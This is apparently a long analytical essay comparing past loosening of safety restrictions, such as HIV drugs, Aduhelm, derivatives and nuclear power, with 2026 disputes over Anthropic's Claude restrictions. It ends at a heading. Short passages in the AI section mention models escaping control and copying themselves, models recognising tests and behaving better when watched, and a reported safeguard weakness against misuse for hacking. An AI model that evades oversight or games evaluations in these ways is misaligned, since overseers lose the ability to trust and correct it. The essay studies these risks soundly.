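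That year the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues published a study of whether the deadlines affected safety. Carpenter revised the figures after the FDA pointed out mistakes. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, about 13 (15%) later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with about 11 (5%) of 226 others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred times.

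The harm from deadlines remains unproven. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs they find most doubtful, and those drugs would then reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. The numbers are also so small that the result depends on how researchers classify a few drugs. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others. They corrected what they considered errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no reliable link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in that answer.

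The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, is much harder to defend. Millions of patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and the manufacturer, Biogen, estimated that sales might peak at $18 billion a year. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its large trials because an independent committee found they were unlikely to succeed. The company later argued that fuller data from one trial showed a benefit at the highest dose, but the other trial showed no benefit.

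*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that FDA officials and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. They jointly wrote the briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, even though the agency's statisticians doubted the data. None of the advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval. After an internal council also responded unfavorably in April 2021, the FDA switched to accelerated approval, which it had not been considering, and granted it after three weeks of review. The surrogate was the amount of amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages. The company set a price of $56,000 a year.

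Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. The Alzheimer's Association believes this denied patients access to an approved treatment. It also meant that a second body, uninvolved in the approval, examined the evidence. Few patients took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in January 2024. Practical Neurology's *Biogen Announces Cancelation of Aduhelm, Redirection Towards Leqembi* (2024) reported that the company cited no concerns about safety or effectiveness and ended the confirmatory trial. Patients therefore never learned whether the drug worked, which the trial was supposed to establish after accelerated approval. The surrogate may still have had some value, because a related drug, Leqembi, later earned ordinary approval after a trial showed that it modestly slowed decline.

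Aducanumab was not typical of the accelerated approval programme. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 24 accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those three drugs have left the market. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council must advise on an application, but the FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without any change. Congress did tighten the system in 2022, after aducanumab. According to AJMC (2025), the changes included a requirement for confirmatory trials to start before accelerated approval.

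The expedited approval routes that activists won for a fatal epidemic later spread to much milder illnesses. *Informed decision‐making* reports that 43 of the 59 drugs the FDA licensed in 2018 went through an expedited route, and that many were for conditions such as gout and high blood pressure, which already had treatments.

The Right to Try Act of 2018 went further than any of these changes by removing the FDA from some decisions. A patient with a life-threatening condition who has run out of approved options can ask a company directly for an experimental drug. Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains that the drug only has to have completed a Phase 1 trial, the first and smallest stage of human testing. President Trump has said the law saved thousands of lives. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs used under the law up to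 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, but does not give the number of patients.

The law changed so little because the FDA had seldom been the obstacle. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) notes that the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients under its older programme in the fiscal years 2019 to 2023, refusing about 32 a year. Companies refuse far more often, and the law does not require them to supply anything. Although campaigners spent years attacking a restriction that blocked almost nobody, they may have helped some patients indirectly by making the older programme better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its forms.

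### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The method seemed likely to lead to new medicines and a great deal of knowledge. Some of the scientists who developed it feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop the riskiest experiments.

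About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under rules that matched the precautions to the suspected danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their proposals into formal guidelines in June 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

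NIH scientists then tested the danger by putting the genes of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and exposing mice to them. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease also concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become a cause of epidemics. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again in the following years, until most experiments needed few special precautions. In 1982 it revised them again but kept them compulsory for the laboratories it funded. The same year, the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

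The people who set and oversaw the rules were far from impartial. Most of those who wrote the first rules were biologists who wanted to do the research, and the NIH both funded the work and regulated it. Critics said the scientists had reduced a public question to a technical one. The government responded in part by adding members from outside science to the committee that advised on the guidelines. By then, some early advocates of caution were complaining that the rules were too slow to change.

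MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's investigation of Asilomar and notes that people sometimes cite the conference as a success for scientists who foresaw a danger. Relaxing the rules looks sound, because it followed tests that could have shown the experiments to be dangerous. It is less clear whether the original rules prevented any harm. If the experiments were safe all along, the rules only delayed them, though nobody could have known that in 1975.

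### Derivatives before 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Companies use derivatives to protect against losses, and banks earn large fees from them. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts between two parties, without a public exchange that records the trade and requires deposits.

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US regulator of futures trading, asked publicly whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed more oversight. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the central bank and the securities regulator objected at once. They argued that even asking could cast doubt on existing contracts, and many officials believed that sophisticated firms would watch each other's risks better than a regulator could. That September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management,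 which held derivatives with a face value above $1 trillion, nearly collapsed, and the central bank arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by other firms. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency for several months from writing new rules. In December 2000 it passed a law that removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the authority of both the futures and securities regulators.

The market was already lightly regulated, so the law mostly prevented new restrictions and secured existing exemptions. The face value of the contracts then grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but no authority could see how much risk any one firm had taken. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay. When house prices fell,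 its customers demanded cash it did not have, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to prevent its failure.

An official inquiry concluded in 2011 that these contracts had contributed significantly to the financial crisis, though some of its members dissented. Most derivatives, such as those on interest rates, played little part, and bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses under any rules. But regulators with the power to demand deposits and records could have limited AIG's promises, or at least known about them. In 2010 Congress required firms to put many of these contracts through clearing houses, which collect deposits from both sides.

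### Restrictions that held or tightened

Nuclear power offered the United States electricity that did not depend on imported oil and produced little air pollution. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Although the accident released little radiation and most studies found no clear effect on public health, the utilities that wanted more reactors could not get the rules loosened.

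US utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident therefore explains less of the later cancellations than people often assume. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. They often finished reactors that were already under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 to more than 110 by 1990. The restrictions made reactors more expensive when utilities already wanted fewer of them.

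Restrictions on nuclear power may have led to deaths. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. Some Americans presumably died because coal plants ran in place of reactors that were never built. More recently, pressure has shifted towards loosening the restrictions. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

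Genetically modified crops met even firmer resistance in Europe. Seed companies wanted to sell them, and some farmers hoped for higher yields and lower spending on pesticides. National governments and the European Union shared authority over approvals. The EU approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and today European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban cultivation in its territory, and more than half have done so.

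Evidence of safety did little to reduce European opposition to genetically modified crops. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. Shoppers saw no benefit to themselves, since the food was neither better nor noticeably cheaper. Many had also lost faith in official assurances in 1996 because of an unrelated food scandal. The British government admitted that year that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after insisting for years that beef was safe.

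Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. Livestock farmers depend on these imports and would notice at once if they stopped. So the authorities that kept genetically modified crops out of European fields allowed the imports, which suggests that the risk from eating the crops was not the deciding factor. Growing them does raise separate questions, such as whether their genes will spread to other plants.

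Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce one, so that later generations inherit the change. It could spare families some inherited diseases. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Dozens of countries already forbade it, and since then the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for it.

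In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then tightened its laws. No country has since created a legal pathway for clinical use of embryo editing, although at least one American start-up has raised money to research it.

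Gene editing that affects only the patient has fared differently from heritable editing. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the same basic tool. The patient consents, doctors can monitor the effects, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Families at risk of passing on a disease can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so the ban on heritable editing withholds a real benefit from relatively few people.

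### What separates the cases

The table summarises these cases. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | What happened | Visible beneficiaries | Could tests settle the risk? | Reversible? | Independent authority | Recent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | Loosened, large gains | Yes, dying patients | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The epidemic itself |
| Review deadlines | Loosened, harm disputed | Patients and companies | Partly | Mostly | Partly, fees fund reviews | No |
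| Aducanumab | Approved, later abandoned | Yes, patients and Biogen | Yes, but the key trial stopped | Mostly | Weak at the FDA, stronger at Medicare | No |
| Right to Try | Loosened, little used | Yes, dying patients | Partly | Not for the patient | Removed | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Loosened in stages, no known disaster | Scientists, later patients | Largely | Not if an organism spread | Partly | No |
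| Derivatives | Loosened, severe losses | Banks and their clients | Hardly | Not in a crisis | Weak | A near miss in 1998 |
| US nuclear power | Tightened | Utilities, few others | Partly | Not after contamination | Yes | Yes |
| Modified crops in Europe | Mostly held | Seed companies, some farmers | Largely | Partly | Yes | Infected beef |
| Heritable gene editing | Held | Few families | Only over lifetimes | No | Yes | The 2018 scandal |

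Whether a restriction was loosened seems to be best explained by whether the people who stood to benefit were organised. The FDA listened to patients, the Treasury listened to banks, and scientists largely wrote their own rules. The strength of this pressure is a poor guide to whether loosening was wise, since people campaigned as sincerely for aducanumab as for HIV drugs.

Whether loosening the restrictions went well depended more on testing. HIV researchers and molecular biologists had measurements that could have shown they were wrong, and regulators kept collecting those measurements after relaxing the rules. Loosening the rules on derivatives made it much harder for authorities to find out what the danger was. Aducanumab falls between these cases. The evidence could be obtained, but regulators approved the drug before they had it, and the company then had little reason to finish the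 research.

An independent authority helped even after another had given way, as when Medicare restricted coverage of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after the FDA approved it. Reversibility mattered most in gene editing, where regulators permitted edits that affect only the patient and refused edits that can be inherited. But a formal power to reverse a decision may go unused. The FDA could have withdrawn aducanumab's approval at any time, but Biogen eventually withdrew the drug for its own reasons.

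Disasters have often preceded tighter rules. *Will 20th century patient safeguards be reversed in the 21st century?* gives examples from American medicine, including a drug dissolved in antifreeze, the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and a contraceptive device that left women infertile. However, the near collapse of Long-Term Capital Management did not stop Congress from loosening financial rules two years later. The rescue had worked and ordinary people had lost nothing, so officials could treat the episode as proof that the system could cope.

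Nine cases cannot establish any of this. Four of them involve the same agency, and a reform in one led to the next, so they are hardly independent. Leaving out the three later drug cases gives three restrictions that keepers loosened and three that held or tightened. If a feature were present in three of these six at random, it would match the outcome perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With five unrelated features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41%. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can easily bias doubtful entries. Other cases, such as leaded petrol or the internet, might give a different pattern.

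### Where AI fits

A restricted AI system that has found a cure creates the same kind of pressure as the HIV drugs did. Real patients know what they are waiting for, and some of them are right that the people controlling access are too slow. The risk differs because the harm from a system that escaped control would not be limited to people who had chosen to use it, and a regulator could not stop it as the FDA could stop the sale of a bad AIDS drug.

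Like the biologists at Asilomar, developers who restrict their own AI models raised the alarm about their own work, match precautions to suspected danger, and benefit if the rules relax. The comparison is weakest on testing, because AI models, unlike bacteria in a mouse, increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. A test that finds no danger therefore justifies less relaxation for AI than it did for recombinant DNA.

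Derivatives are probably the most worrying parallel to AI. Regulators knew less than the firms, competition rewarded whoever took the most risk, and the market grew faster than anyone's understanding of it. Officials also trusted the firms to police themselves, much as they trust AI companies to under the White House accord of September 2026. A government can refund depositors and rescue an insurer, but it may have no such remedy for an AI system that copies itself to computers around the world.

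AI has less in common with the technologies whose restrictions held. Unlike genetically modified crops in Europe, it has many satisfied users, and it has not had an accident as memorable to the public as Three Mile Island. If such an accident occurs, governments may tighten the rules quickly and keep them strict even after the evidence has changed.

Heritable editing, like AI, can involve steps that can't be undone, and the ban on it has survived partly because most families have another way to get what they want. The company in the medical case could create a similar alternative by paying for enough ordinary laboratories to develop the system's designs without delay. Patients would then have much less reason to ask for the system itself to be connected.

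## Two disputes of 2026 over restrictions on AI models

In February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. Those limits stood in the way of a military advantage. In June the same government imposed a new limit on Claude, and security experts asked it to lift the limit because they wanted to use the models to find software flaws before attackers do.

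### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote after Anthropic sued. In July 2025 the Department also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

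Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These prohibitions were only written terms. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

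In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. He also wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very grave. Congress could address the first concern by changing the law, and the second could be resolved if Claude did better in tests.

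On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that wording. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the military needed a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

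Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

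### The Department's case

The Department's main argument is about who should decide, and it applies whether or not the two limits are wise. Voters can remove a president who fights wars badly or spies on citizens, but not the chief executive of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A supplier that can forbid surveillance this year could forbid the defence of a particular ally next year, perhaps because it has customers on the other side. The Department also asked only for lawful uses, so Congress and the courts could still forbid uses they thought wrong.

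Officials also told Axios that the military could not litigate individual uses with a supplier. Michael stated in court papers that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to phone for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. An officer facing an attack may not have time to get permission this way.

The same Axios report gives the example of an AI-controlled weapon that might destroy a swarm of attacking drones almost instantly, but have a small chance of also firing on a civilian flight. If that chance were one in a million per use, 100,000 uses would carry about a 10% chance of at least one such disaster. Whether to accept that risk depends on how many people the weapon would save and what the alternatives are. The military knows far more about both than Anthropic does, and is accountable for the soldiers who die without the weapon.

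The Department also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael concluded the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that he had no objection to that use. But Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Department's lawyer told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company that trains every new version of a model could also build its moral views into one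 without announcing them.

These are good reasons for the Department to switch to another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but weaker reasons for barring other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The argument that elected government should decide supports a vote in Congress at least as well as it supports a clause written by a cabinet secretary. Congress had not passed limits on military AI when Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) appeared in late April, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons has long been a directive that the Department wrote and can revise. Limiting use to what is "lawful" therefore leaves much of the decision to the Department. But Congress's failure to act does not give a company democratic authority to act in its place.

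### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. By then the government's lawyers had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had delivered, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. They still argued that the Department could not trust Anthropic.

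Lin did not believe that distrust explained the penalties. The Department had accepted the same limits for two years, and officials described them as a security risk only after the dispute became public. She also pointed out that federal agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model while the government called the company a danger. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier but struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

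The appeals court in Washington had to apply a broader 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Department. The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that motives do not matter. Anthropic shapes what Claude will refuse each time it trains a new version, and the Department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

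The two courts' opposite results don't contradict each other because they concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that officials acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin also found no record that the Department had considered milder measures, but the majority thought the Department could make a "clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude.

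The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that "manipulate" refers to deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a developer may be designated a supply chain risk for openly training a safety restriction into a model it sells to the military.

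Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, because they leave out the requests the court turned down.

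### What the other developers accepted

The Department had other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work, and a source told Axios in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the Department may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but adds that OpenAI will run them in the cloud with its own safety systems, will not install them on devices such as drones, and can update the classifiers that check how the military uses them. The document also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

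OpenAI argues, with some justification, that this protects the public better than a usage policy would. Anthropic's contract had stricter wording, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. The arrangement's value depends on what would happen if the Department ordered something lawful that crossed a red line. A classifier could block the request, but the Department could then point to a contract that permits all lawful purposes.

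In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* describes a clause under which the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract reportedly gives Google no veto. The accounts of the Google and xAI terms come mostly from anonymous sources, and the full Google contract is classified.

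| Developer | Permitted military use | Stated limits | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Most uses | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not enforce the limits |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Three red lines | OpenAI |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Human oversight of surveillance and weapons, without a veto | Google, which must adjust them if the government asks |
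| xAI | "All lawful use" | Not known | Not known |

On the competition view, a company gives up a restriction when keeping it becomes too expensive. Anthropic kept its two limits although it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it to ask how the ban affected them. So a company can refuse a very powerful customer, at least if it has plenty of others. A company that earned most of its income from the Department might have dropped the limits.

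The Department still got AI on its own terms despite Anthropic's refusal. The two limits still exist, but they now cover a smaller share of the military's AI, as the competition view would predict. Google also appears to have conceded more in April than OpenAI had two months earlier. Rivalry was only part of the cause, because the Department was pressing all four companies. One participant told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic had helpfully "set the tone" for the talks with its rivals.

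The other views explain less of this dispute. Lin's account of the negotiations gives no sign that Claude argued for looser terms, and officials wanted Claude because it worked well. Hegseth attacked the limits openly and set a deadline, so they did not wear away through habit. The military's reliance on Claude mattered, though, because it made the prospect of a supplier withdrawing support more alarming.

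The Department's case for lifting the limits also differed from the usual argument that a restriction is unnecessary, because it rested on the Department's authority. The published record contains no test showing that Claude could control weapons reliably. Neither side was an impartial keeper of the limits, since the Department wanted a military advantage and Anthropic had staked its reputation on them. Independent trials could have narrowed the disagreement about weapons but not settled the one about surveillance, which was over what the law should allow.

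### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, four months after the government had demanded fewer restrictions, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. The company later explained that researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic did not think the concern justified the order.

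Two days later more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, published a letter asking the government to lift the order. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they argued that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them already used other models for similar work. They said Chinese models were only months behind American ones, and that the order took a good tool away from defenders while barely slowing attackers. They also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing such risks in future.

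The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic could restore Mythos 5, the more powerful version, only to American organisations that the federal government had approved. Anthropic had previously chosen the customers for Mythos 5 itself, so access to it was more restricted than before the order.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) mentions no repair to Fable 5's safeguards and no new test of them. It describes a change in who may use Mythos 5, but the reported weakness was in Fable 5. The public account therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic fixed the problem before Fable 5 came back.

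### Pressure, repair or second thoughts

One reading is that pressure to restore a useful tool led to the reversal. In their letter 16 days earlier, the experts argued that the order did more harm than good, but they did not claim that anyone had fixed the weakness. Some of the signatories had lost a tool they wanted, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers buy. The government also had reason to want the models back, because agencies had been arranging since April to use an earlier version of Mythos.

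Anthropic may instead have fixed the problem. A developer can retrain a classifier within 18 days if the fault is narrow enough. If officials had issued the order because of a weakness in Fable 5, releasing it to everyone while the weakness remained would be strange. Officials were also still cautious in general. On 26 June, four days before lifting the order, they had OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved.

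Officials may also have decided that the order had been a mistake. If other models could already do what the weakness allowed, the weakness added little danger, and lifting the order would have been justified even without a repair. The experts argued something close to this. They had an interest in the answer, but so did almost everyone who knew enough to judge.

The timing fits all three explanations. The treatment of Mythos 5 is more informative, because the experts asked the government to lift the restrictions on both models and it fully lifted them for only one. Pressure alone is therefore a poor explanation, though it may well have hastened the outcome. A repair and a change of mind are both plausible, and the Amazon researchers could help distinguish them by repeating their test on the version Anthropic released. They could report whether the test still succeeded and keep the method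 private.

This case supports the fourth view better than the Pentagon dispute does, because the experts claimed that the restriction withheld a real benefit and prevented little harm. It does not support the persuasion view, since people made every argument for the models' return. Habit had no time to develop because the models were only days old. Competition was a factor mainly through fear of China. The experts cited that fear as a reason to lift the restriction, and Hegseth also had it in mind when he pressed for unrestricted military AI.

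In February Anthropic defended restrictions it had written, and in June it objected to one the government had written. A critic could conclude that the company supports limits only when it controls them. Anthropic might reply that it judged each limit on the evidence and found the June order too broad. It had a financial reason to find the order too broad, since the order took its newest products off the market, but in February it had a financial reason to give in.

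### Public opinion as a force against loosening

Most Americans would probably prefer tighter restrictions to looser ones. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The question was about speed, though, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still want the army to have the best available model or a cure to be released immediately.

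A widely shared opinion changes elections only if people vote on it and the candidates disagree. Suppose 100,000 people vote and a candidate wins by 51% to 49%. If 64,000 of those voters think AI is moving too fast, and 3% of them switch from the winner to the loser for that reason, the result reverses. But when majorities of both parties agree, both candidates can promise caution, and the issue then changes no votes. Gun control shows how long a popular measure can wait. In 2013 more than 80% of Americans favoured background checks on all gun sales, but a proposal to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Its opponents were fewer, but they cared more and were better organised.

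People can also act as customers. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department, users pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by publishing details of its contract and answering questions online. Anthropic may therefore have won back some of the business it lost by refusing. However, the App Store chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so it does not show how many people stopped using ChatGPT or stayed with Claude. The backlash also did not deter Google from signing a more permissive agreement two months later.

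Organised opinion did not decide the court case either. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the appeals court. The Department won, although the docket compiled by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one brief on its side.

The opinions of a developer's own staff may count for more than those of the public, because an AI company can't easily replace its engineers. In 2018 Google gave up a contract to analyse drone footage for the military after a damaging employee revolt. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers'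 competitor. But Google's staff did not stop it from signing its classified agreement in 2026, which was much broader than the 2018 contract.

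## Whether commitments made in advance hold

A commitment made before a benefit appears should protect the people who maintain safety restrictions from pressure, because they can decide before patients are waiting or a rival is ahead, but those who make such a commitment can usually cancel it. After its employees revolted in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI, and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon 14 months later.

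### Why a good plan stops looking good

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a wise and well-meaning government may break a promise it was right to make. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build dams on a flood plain, to encourage people to live somewhere safer. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them, so it builds the dams. People who foresee this build the houses. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, although nobody's aims have changed.

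The same thing could happen in the medical case. Suppose a year of safety tests would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.04 percentage points, saving 40,000 expected lives. The regulator announces that the system may not run a laboratory until the company has done the tests. If the company does them before the system finds a cure, no patient has to wait. If the cure arrives first, insisting on the tests would lose 50,000 lives to save 40,000, so an impartial regulator would waive them. A company that expects this has no reason to pay for early tests. The regulator's threat works only if the company believes the regulator would carry it out even when doing so would lose more lives than it saved.

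In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster studied commitments that fail because a person's own judgement changes. In his central example, from Homer, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. Elster defines binding oneself as making one decision in order to make a later one more likely, by setting up some process in the outside world. This excludes private resolutions and restraints that the person can undo.

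Arrangements of this kind, called commitment devices, help some people. In an experiment reported by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman in 2010, a Philippine bank offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were still about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not offered it. Because the bank held the money, a smoker who weakened could not get it back by changing the rules.

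Elster grew more doubtful about applying the idea of binding oneself in advance to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitutions often let one group bind another, and that nothing outside a society can make it keep its commitments. Outsiders such as courts, regulators and customers could make a company keep a promise, but only if the company has given them the power to do so.

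### Anthropic's pledge to pause

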